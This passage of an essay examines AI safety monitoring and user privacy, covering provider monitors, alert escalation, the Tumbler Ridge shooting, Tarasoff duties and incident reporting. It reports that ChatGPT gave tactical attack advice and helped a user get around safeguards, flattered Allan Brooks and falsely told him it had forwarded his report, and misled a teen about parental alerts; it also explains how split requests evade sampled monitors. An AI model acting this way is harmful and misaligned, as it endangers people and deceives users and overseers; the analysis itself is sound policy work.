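5. If they find a pattern of misuse, the hospital gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

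Anthropic's system examines a rolling window of traffic and writes up what it finds as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security team then looks up the conversations in its own storage.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | The customer, under zero data retention; OpenAI, in another version | The customer, if it chooses this option |
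| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the provider's staff see | An alert's category and severity | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who investigates a flag | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI to appeal | The customer |
| Main exception | Images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review | OpenAI says other leading providers have the same legal duty to report such images |

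Because OpenAI's system samples exchanges, it can miss attacks split into harmless-looking requests. If the classifier refers none of an attacker's ten requests and the system keeps a random 5% of exchanges, the chance that it keeps two or more of them to compare is only about 9%. To catch such attacks, the classifier therefore has to refer many innocent exchanges, which the hospital then has to store. Keeping all recent traffic avoids this weakness but means storing far more patients' information.

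In both systems, the provider's computers can still read the conversations. The monitor has to decrypt a record to examine it, so the customer's keys have to work for the provider's software. The customer therefore relies on that software not to copy the text elsewhere. Gogia thinks that such a system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. An enclave with remote attestation would help with verification. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI has begun testing this with a small group of business customers.

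In other settings, hardware enclaves have not removed doubts about privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, later cut off three of them, one of which apparently ran models only in enclaves.

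OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a particular model and customer, after written notice. One alternative stores the customer's encrypted content on OpenAI's computers, where nobody reviews it unless the law requires it. Under another, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, its staff may read flagged content when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A hospital could therefore sign up for a system whose contents nobody at OpenAI can read, and later lose its eligibility.

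Appeals also get harder. If OpenAI restricts a customer based on a category and a severity, its staff don't know what the customer did unless the customer shows them the conversation. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems.

### People who confide in consumer chatbots

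None of this covers people who confide in ChatGPT through personal accounts. OpenAI designed its system for eligible businesses and developers, and Axios notes that its zero-retention controls do not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's June rule left its consumer plans unchanged because the company already kept conversations on those plans.

Yet these are probably the most private conversations either company handles. OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that people's AI accounts may be among "the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have", and compared them with what people tell a doctor or lawyer. OpenAI now protects a bank's draft contract from its own staff better than it protects the widower's description of his wife's death.

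The systems also look for different harms. Anthropic's looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords, and both companies want to catch AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Pogorelec mentions, for example, an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A monitor built to find that kind of operation isn't designed to detect that a lonely man has stopped seeing his friends.

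The gap is understandable, because banks have lawyers, security teams and enough money to take their business elsewhere. They can also investigate an alert, whereas the widower has no security department to send one to. Providers could still give consumers part of the protection, such as storage that the provider's staff cannot open.

### The same design in a therapy chatbot

Suppose the widower instead uses a therapy app from a small company that gets its model from OpenAI or Anthropic. That company is a business customer, so it may qualify for one of the new systems. If it does, the widower would be better protected from the model provider's staff than if he had used ChatGPT directly.

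However, the "customer" in these designs is the therapy company. It stores his conversations, controls the keys and investigates the flags, so its employees can read what he says about his wife. Giving the customer this access is reasonable for a bank, because the prompts are its own staff's work, but for a therapy app it brings back human review, possibly at a company with weaker security than OpenAI's. If the monitor flags the app for making patients dependent, the alert goes to a business that may earn more when patients keep talking.

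Thirty days of records is also too short to detect this harm. A man who has always talked to the app for three hours a night looks the same over the last 30 days as one who built up to it from ten minutes. To tell them apart, the monitor could keep one figure for each week, such as the total minutes of conversation. Six months would take 26 numbers, and the app could delete the conversations much sooner.

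A better design would treat the widower as the customer. His phone would hold his weekly figures and any conversations he wanted to keep, or store them elsewhere, encrypted with a key that only he had. The monitor would run on the phone, or in an enclave if it were too large for the phone. It could show him that he now spends 18 times as long talking to the app as he did in the spring. The company would receive at most a differentially private count of such warnings across all its users.

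The widower could delete his history whenever he liked, and the monitor would have to start over. That is acceptable when the monitor exists for his benefit. But allowing deletion would make the monitor useless against Houze's attacker, who would delete everything after each question. This is presumably why OpenAI does not let its customers erase records early. A provider that wants one system for both purposes will therefore tend to keep more about the widower than he needs.

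### Courts and bankruptcies

A court can order a company to keep or hand over the conversations it stores, even if the company has followed its privacy policy. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. Most of those users had nothing to do with the case. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

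The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. The new systems change that a little because the customer now stores up to 30 days of records. A court could order a therapy company to keep those records longer and hand them over, and patients could not count on a judge to extend the privilege from *Jaffee v. Redmond* to software. Lawyers could also seek the weekly figures, for example to show in a custody case how dependent a father had become on a chatbot.

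Bankruptcy exposes conversations because they may be among the few valuable things a failed company owns. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Attorneys general from 42 states then moved to block the sale of its users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, pending court approval. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, says that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

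Leaving out users under 18 protects those who could least be expected to foresee a sale. The adults who chose to confide in Character.AI still had no say in who bought their conversations. If they alone had held the encryption keys, the buyer would not be able to read those conversations.

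## When an alert should reach a person, and whom

Sometimes another person needs to know that a user is in danger, but nobody else can learn this from his conversations if only he can unlock them. Escalation means passing an automated monitor's alert to a person. Its designers have to choose who receives the alert and set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it is sent.

The right threshold depends on the recipient. Let q be the probability that an alert is real, with B and C standing, as before, for the benefit of acting on a real alert and the harm of acting on a false one. Sending the alert does more good than harm on average if qB is greater than (1 − q)C, or

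q > C / (B + C).

Suppose a false alarm to a friend does a twentieth as much harm as a real alert does good. The system should then alert the friend whenever an alert has more than about a 5% chance of being real. If a false alarm to the police does half as much harm as a real alert does good, the system should alert the police only when that chance is above 33%. These ratios are invented, but most realistic ones would also give the police a higher threshold than the friend. The crisis monitor's alerts in the earlier example would meet neither threshold, since fewer than 1% were real.

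### Who could receive an alert

| Recipient | Already knows | May properly learn | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reviewer | Little beyond the account | What the user has knowingly agreed to | Close the account or pass the alert on |
| Treating clinician | The patient's history and diagnosis | Nearly anything that bears on treatment | Phone the patient, see him sooner, arrange emergency care |
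| Parent | The child's daily life | That the child is in danger, but seldom the child's words | Be in the room within minutes |
| Chosen contact | The user, often for years | What the user agreed to in advance | Call or visit |
| Police | Perhaps some earlier incidents | Enough to prevent serious violence | Enter a home, detain someone, remove weapons |

A recipient who knows the user can interpret an alert better, and the alert is less of an intrusion. If a man has joked about death for twenty years, another joke will not alarm his oldest friend, but a reviewer will see only a worrying sentence. A psychiatrist treating someone for depression already knows most of what an alert about suicide would reveal, while a stranger would learn it all at once. Company reviewers know the user least, yet in the best-known case the decision was theirs.

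### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitor flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer the case to them because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its standard for referral at the time. Staff had debated calling the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026).

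On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, including five pupils at its secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared that second account with the police.

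In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria more flexible with the help of mental health and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated monitors' thresholds. She did not mention reviewing other accounts closed under the old criteria, which seems an obvious step after loosening them.

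Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot companies new duties, including crisis intervention. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) says companies would need protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. According to BLG (2026), another law firm, the information regulated services would provide under the bill includes their processes for notifying the police. But Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill would not make companies search proactively for harmful content and that it leaves key details to later regulations.

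In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's attorney general as saying the company would not give the province the chats. Days later, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts, without disclosing its sources. According to the article, as summarized in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar tactical advice about mass killing and, on her second account, helped her get around its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

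The attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them could be held accountable. The national police were still investigating the shooting. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI has since lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret.

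People at OpenAI reviewed this account after a monitor correctly picked it out of an enormous number. If they made a mistake, it was in deciding what to do next. Having people read more of other users' private chats would not have changed that decision, though it might have turned up the second account.

The case shows that a ban is a poor substitute for telling someone. The ban shut Van Rootselaar out of one account, but it left her in the same town with the same intentions and alerted nobody who could check on her. The case also shows why waiting for a complete plan is a weak approach, since people don't necessarily tell a chatbot when and where they will act.

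Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting is much less certain. The local police already knew she was unstable, because officers had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also built a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and posted about guns on Reddit. A report from OpenAI might have led an officer to connect these facts, or it might have led only to another visit.

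Hindsight also makes the old threshold look worse than it may have been. People know about this account because of what its owner did later. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers had seen equally disturbing messages in 1,000 accounts, and one owner later attacked someone. The new criteria would send the police to 999 people who attacked no one. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals to the police. The most useful thing OpenAI could publish is the number of people referred, along with what the police found.

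If the Mother Jones article is accurate, the worst failure was that ChatGPT helped with the attack. A monitor that stopped it from helping would not have needed a human reader or a threshold for calling the police.

### What therapists owe to people they have never met

American therapists have faced a similar problem for fifty years. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the case that created it. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police that he needed to be confined. The officers found him rational and let him go after getting him to promise to stay away from her, and he later killed her.

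Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect potential victims. The duty arises once a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person. A therapist in California can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose some duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a warning without requiring one, and four that do neither.

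Poddar's doctors had escalated the threat to the recipient most people would think of first. Tarasoff's parents argued that someone should have warned her or her family, or confined Poddar. Changing the doctors' threshold for escalation would have made no difference to her, because they had already recognized the danger.

The main objection to a lower threshold is that it drives people away from help. If patients expect their therapist to report angry fantasies, they will keep those fantasies to themselves or stop coming. Justice Stevens relied on similar reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond*.

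Some simple algebra shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose a strict rule catches a share a of the dangerous people who talk, and a looser rule catches a larger share b but makes a share d of them stop talking. The looser rule catches more of them only if

(1 − d)b > a.

If a policy would raise the share of dangerous people caught, among those who keep talking, from 30% to 60%, it catches more overall as long as fewer than half of the dangerous people go silent. Even then it may do harm overall, because people who were never dangerous will also stop talking and lose whatever good the conversations did them. For a chatbot, the share of dangerous people who go silent is hard to measure, since the company can't question the people who have left or tell what the others are holding back.

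### Whether the duty transfers to a company

The logic of *Tarasoff*, as Fortune (2026) puts it, is that someone with special knowledge of a serious threat may have to act if they are in a position to address it. Applied to a chatbot company, the argument needs five premises:

1. The company knows about a serious threat.
2. It can tell a serious threat from angry talk.
3. It can identify somebody to protect.
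4. It can do something that would protect them.
5. The protection is worth the loss of confidentiality.

OpenAI knew something about Van Rootselaar after its reviewers looked at her account. What a company knows is less clear when only software has raised a flag. Lior describes a lawsuit that a father filed against Google in March 2026 over the suicide of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. A therapist who noticed 38 warning signs could hardly claim ignorance, but a company could say that no employee noticed any of them. However, the *Tarasoff* duty also covers what a therapist should have determined, and a court might apply that standard to a company that ignored its own monitor.

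Predicting violence is the hardest requirement to meet. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to do it, and they see their patients in person. A reviewer has only text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. OpenAI's use of mental health experts for difficult cases should help, but an expert reading a transcript still can't see the person's face or ask what they meant.

Poddar had a particular victim in mind, but many conversations about violence don't involve one. Lior notes that courts have disagreed about such cases. Some ask whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection to the victim. The difference matters a great deal for privacy because, if the company has nobody to warn, a duty to protect becomes in practice a duty to report its customers to the police.

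Unlike a therapist, a company can't see the user tomorrow or arrange a hospital bed. Before O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had not set up the direct police contacts that Canada's ministers wanted. But a company controls the chatbot that is giving the user advice about weapons, whereas a therapist's patient may get that advice from anyone. That seems a good reason for a strong duty to prevent harm through the product itself, and a weaker reason for a duty to report.

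Lior thinks the duty may sit more comfortably with software companies than with therapists because norms of confidentiality are weaker online. That is probably true legally, but it is less convincing as a moral argument because it treats users' lack of legal protection as a reason to expose them further. People can also confide in a chatbot as deeply as in a therapist: Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had kept from hers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that such conversations should be confidential, comparing them with therapy. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo answers that this confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending. Companies that want the privileges of therapists should expect to take on some of their duties.

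The biggest difference between a therapist and a company with millions of users is scale. A therapist breaks the confidence of one patient after listening to him, while the company has to search everybody's conversations to find the few it should report. Lior acknowledges that an overly broad duty could encourage surveillance, which governments might misuse. It could also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they would know nothing, although she expects courts to reject such willful blindness.

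A narrow duty transfers best. Once a trained person at a company has read a conversation and concluded that somebody is in serious danger, doing nothing is hard to defend. This duty doesn't require the company to search conversations for danger, and Lior likewise favors leaving them inaccessible unless a classifier flags them. The duty would rarely apply to a toy with a built-in monitor that sends no reports. A court would have to distinguish that toy's maker, who gave up knowledge to protect children's privacy, from a company that gave it up to avoid lawsuits.

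### How OpenAI's alerts work

OpenAI has two features that alert people in a user's life. It launched parental alerts in September 2025 and Trusted Contact, for adults, in May 2026. The rules below come from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A teenager and one parent or guardian who have linked accounts | An adult and one other adult who has accepted the role |
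| What can set it off | Serious self-harm concerns, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Serious concerns about suicide |
| Who checks first | Trained reviewers, though the process for closed accounts may differ | Trained reviewers |
| What the recipient gets | The type of concern, with no transcript | A note that suicide came up in a worrying way, with no transcript |
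| Who can end it | Either person, and the parent is told if the teenager does | Either person |

OpenAI added the alerts about closed accounts in July 2026, Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). A parent in Van Rootselaar's position could now learn of a ban if the child was a minor and had linked accounts. OpenAI said in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that it will share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect a teenager.

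OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature handles the user's consent unusually well. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), before any human review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify his contact, encourages him to get in touch himself, and suggests how to begin. If he doesn't see that message, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose. The contact is a better person to alert than a stranger at OpenAI, but a stranger there still has to read the conversation first, usually within an hour if the company meets its target.

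OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact give no figures on how many people have enrolled, how many alerts were justified, or whether the feature reduced harm. There is more evidence about parental alerts, and most of it is discouraging. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers played four teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

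In longer tests that ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before OpenAI launched its new mode for teenagers in August 2026, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. These tests don't give a rate of missed alerts, because the testers sent hundreds of alarming messages from a few accounts, and a single alert might reasonably cover many of them.

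The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of history rather than on how serious a message is. That is plausible but based on very few accounts. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had, so the delay can't explain every missed alert. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, which if anything would favor a gentler verdict.

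The tests did not measure false alarms or whether an alert helps a family. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute says it is also unclear how many families have linked accounts. Even without such figures, it is troubling that ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. A teenager who believes this and then sees her mother get an alert has good reason to stop confiding in chatbots, and perhaps in her mother too.

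### When the parent is the danger

Amara, 14, is one of four teenagers the institute invented. Her mother is dead, her father abuses her, and she asks ChatGPT to help her end her life. Her tester warned that her father would kill her if the chatbot contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, as it did for the other three teenagers, but an alert might have been worse for Amara than no alert.

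ChatGPT's current rules don't let her choose a better recipient than her father. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and she can't use the adult feature. If she unlinks her account to stop the alerts, her father is notified of that too. Even from a notification without a transcript, he could infer that she has been talking about what happens at home.

When a teenager links her account, the system could prompt her to privately name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, who would receive the alert if she had said she was afraid of her parent. The parent should not be able to see this choice. She may be too frightened to name anyone, so the system also needs a default recipient, such as a children's crisis service with trained staff.

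It is hard to decide when an alert should bypass a parent. A teenager who writes "My dad will kill me" usually means that she expects a scolding. If the system takes her literally, the alert goes to a counselor, who can phone the father ten minutes later if he is safe to contact. But if the system dismisses a real threat, it may alert the person she fears while she is in crisis. Bypassing a parent should therefore require much less evidence than raising an alert. The monitor still has to notice the fear, and a reviewer may have to check it, so protecting Amara from her father may mean that a stranger reads what she wrote.

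An alternative is to send nothing unless she agrees. The chatbot would keep offering to connect her to a counselor. This preserves her trust and avoids alerting her father, but it could leave her without help if she refuses when she needs it. At 14, contacting the crisis service without her agreement seems justified if she has an explicit plan, but not if she is complaining about her father's temper.

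### Alerts to a clinician

Some therapy software, such as that of the British company Limbic, works alongside clinics that already treat the patient. Suppose a clinic gives the patient with bipolar disorder a chatbot to use between appointments, and he writes that he has stopped taking his lithium. An alert could work like this:

1. At his first appointment, he agrees which kinds of messages the clinic may see and how quickly it will respond.
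2. The monitor flags the message, and the chatbot tells him that it is notifying the clinic.
3. The clinician on duty sees his name, the flagged exchange and his treatment record.
4. The clinician phones him, decides how urgent the problem is, and records whether the alert was right.

A friend might think nothing of the message, and a general monitor for suicidal language could miss it, but his psychiatrist would see the danger immediately. The last step also gives the clinic a count of false alarms without any outsider reading a conversation. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, 200 patients with one session each per day would produce about two false alarms daily, which a clinic could check by phone.

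The institute reports that when its testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a call within 15 minutes. A small clinic would struggle to respond that quickly at three in the morning. Receiving alerts would also expose the clinic to legal risk, because an alert left unread until Monday might be evidence that a therapist should have recognized the danger. Clinicians may reasonably refuse alerts unless the software sends the overnight ones elsewhere.

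Alerting the therapist helps least with someone like Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist. If she had known that the software could alert the therapist, she might have hidden them from the software too. Such alerts mostly help patients who are at least partly willing for their clinician to know.

### A reviewer from the user's own circle

Trusted Contact sends a warning to a friend after a company reviewer has read the conversation. A more private version would bypass the company. The monitor would run on the user's phone or in an enclave, and the alert would go directly to someone the user chose, with as much of the conversation as they agreed to share. Anthropic's business customers already investigate their own flags in a somewhat similar way.

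The argument for alerting a friend is that she makes a better observer than a contractor. The user picked her, can talk to her about what she saw and can dismiss her, but he can't do any of this with a contractor. She can also recognize a bad joke, notice that he hasn't answered his phone for two days, and knock on his door. Because each friend handles only one user's alerts, the company doesn't need to hire more strangers to review them as its customer base grows.

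The obvious weakness of alerting a trusted contact is that she may misjudge the situation. NPR quotes Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, as saying that someone who intends to die needs a person trained in assessing suicide risk. A frightened friend may panic and call the police, or accept "I'm fine" because she badly wants it to be true. OpenAI tells trusted contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. That is kind and sensible, but it leaves nobody in the arrangement with that responsibility after the alert goes out.

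A chosen contact can also have a conflict of interest. A controlling husband may insist on being his wife's contact, and the feature would then report her distress to the person causing it. Friends and relatives are also poor judges of whether the user threatens others, since they may prefer to protect the user from the police. When the risk is violence against a third party, someone other than the user's friends and relatives has to be able to act, and the user can't have a veto over who that is.

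Friends tire of false alarms faster than professionals do. At the earlier error rate, a daily chatbot user would trigger three or four a year. By the fifth worried phone call, the friend may start to ignore the alerts, and the user may feel like a nuisance. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people already turn to chatbots because they feel they are a burden to others. These people may be the least likely to name a contact, and a lonely person who has stopped seeing friends may have nobody to name.

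Companies could reduce some of these problems by letting the friend share the decision with a trained crisis worker. The alert could include a button that connects her to the worker, who would see only what she chose to show and could tell her whether to call, visit or get emergency help. The user could agree to this when he enrolled. Someone with no friend to name could choose the crisis service instead, and would at least know beforehand who might read his words.

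## Learning from incident reports

An incident report is an account of a harm or near-harm that someone who knows of it sends to a provider, a regulator or a public database. Sometimes a person notices a failure before any software detects it. For example, a mother in the next room may hear a talking toy bear tell her four-year-old that dishwasher tablets taste like berries. She takes the dishwasher tablet away from the child and writes to the company that evening.

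The mother decides what goes into her report, unlike a log or an alert, whose contents the provider determines. She can quote the bear's sentence and leave out what her daughter said before it and why the cupboard was unlocked. She was already in the room, so nobody else has to listen, and the company collects nothing from homes where the bear worked properly. She can also describe a failure that nobody at the company had thought to track.

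For incident reporting to work, someone has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the AI system, be able to tell people about it, and know where to send the report.

### People who cannot report

| Person | Notices the harm | Connects it with the AI | Can tell someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant with an AI baby monitor | Perhaps, as discomfort | No | Only by crying |
| Patient with dementia in a care home | Sometimes | Seldom | Yes, but staff may not believe him |
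| User who has died | Perhaps, while alive | Perhaps, while alive | No |
| User who values a harmful chatbot | No | No | Yes |

Parents can report incidents on an infant's behalf, but they see only part of what happens. If the baby monitor fails to wake them and the baby is fine in the morning, they won't know that it failed. They also can't tell whether an employee has watched the video.

Suppose a care home's camera misses a fall, and a man with dementia lies on the floor for an hour. He may have forgotten it by morning. The nurse who finds him can report the fall, but she may blame the wet floor, because an alarm that never sounded is easy to overlook. She may also be reluctant to blame a camera that her employer bought.

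Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned about her chatbot therapist only because her best friend found the conversations. If ChatGPT had deleted each conversation after replying, they would have had nothing to report and no reason to suspect anything.

Users who like a chatbot may be the least likely to complain about it. In May 2025, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He believed it for about three weeks, until he asked Google's Gemini. After that he recognized the harm and its cause, but when he tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him that it had passed the conversation to OpenAI for review. It had no means of doing this, so his report did not reach the company.

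### Where reports can go

| Channel | Child's room | Therapy chatbot | Hospital or care home | Adult's bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. medical device reports | No, for ordinary toys | No, if sold for wellness | Yes, if the system is a medical device | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Possibly, from August 2028 | Seldom | Mainly breaches of fundamental rights | Robots, through separate machinery rules |
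| California's SB 243 | Toys that act as companions | Yes, if it acts as a companion | Unlikely | Not ordinary smart speakers |
| U.S. product safety reports | Yes, mainly for physical dangers | No | Seldom | Speakers and robots |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Medical devices.** American law requires manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals to report certain harms from medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Patients and their families may report voluntarily.

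These rules hardly apply to therapy chatbots. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, none for mental health. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA does not review. Singh and colleagues say that many developers choose that label to avoid the device rules.

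*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

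Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, but it applies to little so far because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays those rules until December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as employment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later group includes toys and medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Even after those dates, the rules will not cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly, so a toy bear launched in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

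Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that even an AI component with no safety function counts as safety-related if its failure would endanger people's health. The toy's maker might also argue that conversation is only entertainment, but bad advice about dishwasher tablets plainly could endanger someone's health.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device law covers injuries. A hospital camera's failure to detect a fall would be reported under medical device law, but Article 73 might apply if the camera recorded patients undressing without a legal basis. Household robots will probably come under machinery law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law, including incident reporting, by August 2028.

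All these duties depend on the company learning about the harm. A toy maker that protects privacy by not receiving conversations learns about a dangerous reply only if a parent tells it, so its legal duty depends on voluntary reports. A regulator that allows such a design should at least require an easy way to report, such as an address printed on the toy.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting July 1, 2027. Companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include personal information about users. The office will publish the data.

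That is good for privacy, but the number measures what the monitor did rather than how users fared. If the crisis monitor in the earlier example displayed a crisis line at every alert, the company would report 10,094 referrals per million sessions, only 95 of them for real crises. A company whose monitor missed every crisis could report zero and look much safer. The count would be more useful if the law also required companies to report their number of users and the monitor's measured error rates.

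**Product safety law** covers the toy as an object. Companies that make, import or sell consumer goods in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, though they may first take up to ten working days to investigate. Parents can report on the commission's website, SaferProducts.gov, which publishes reports without the sender's name. This system is fairly well suited to a toy that recommends dishwasher tablets, because a child could be poisoned. Because the law mainly concerns physical injury and illness, it is a poor fit for the owl's advice to keep abuse secret.

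The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone about any kind of AI system. It mostly archives already published material, such as O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge. It can preserve a case that would otherwise disappear, but it is a poor source on harms in bedrooms, because people seldom describe such harms to journalists.

### How much goes unreported

Hospitals provide the best evidence, because they have trained staff, written procedures, and medical records to compare with the reports. The inspector general of the U.S. health department (HHS OIG) studied 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. Its reviewers identified 299 harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals later answered questions about 266 of these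 events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of the 266 in any reporting or surveillance system, and the investigators couldn't tell whether another 16% had been recorded.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and recording the event was not standard practice for another 18%. The report adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. According to HHS OIG, an earlier inquiry, published in 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events.

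Hospitals did not always report harm to outside authorities, even when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed up on the 94 events that hospitals had recorded. The law required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. They reported another seven voluntarily.

Reporting improves when it is part of the job. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* contrasts a large English hospital, where routine reporting identified only 5% of adverse events, with a Dutch surgical system that records 85% of serious ones. The Dutch surgeons record complications as part of their daily work. Elsewhere, doctors say they lack time, face long forms, don't know what to report, or never hear what happened to their last report. These obstacles would probably discourage a tired parent even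 more.

Patients can be useful witnesses to harm, and asking them makes a large difference. *Patient safety in primary care* describes a survey in which 29% of 2,582 hospital patients reported a negative effect of their care, and physicians classified 71% of those cases as adverse events. A therapy app could similarly ask its users every few months whether a conversation had made anything worse, and let them answer without attaching the conversation.

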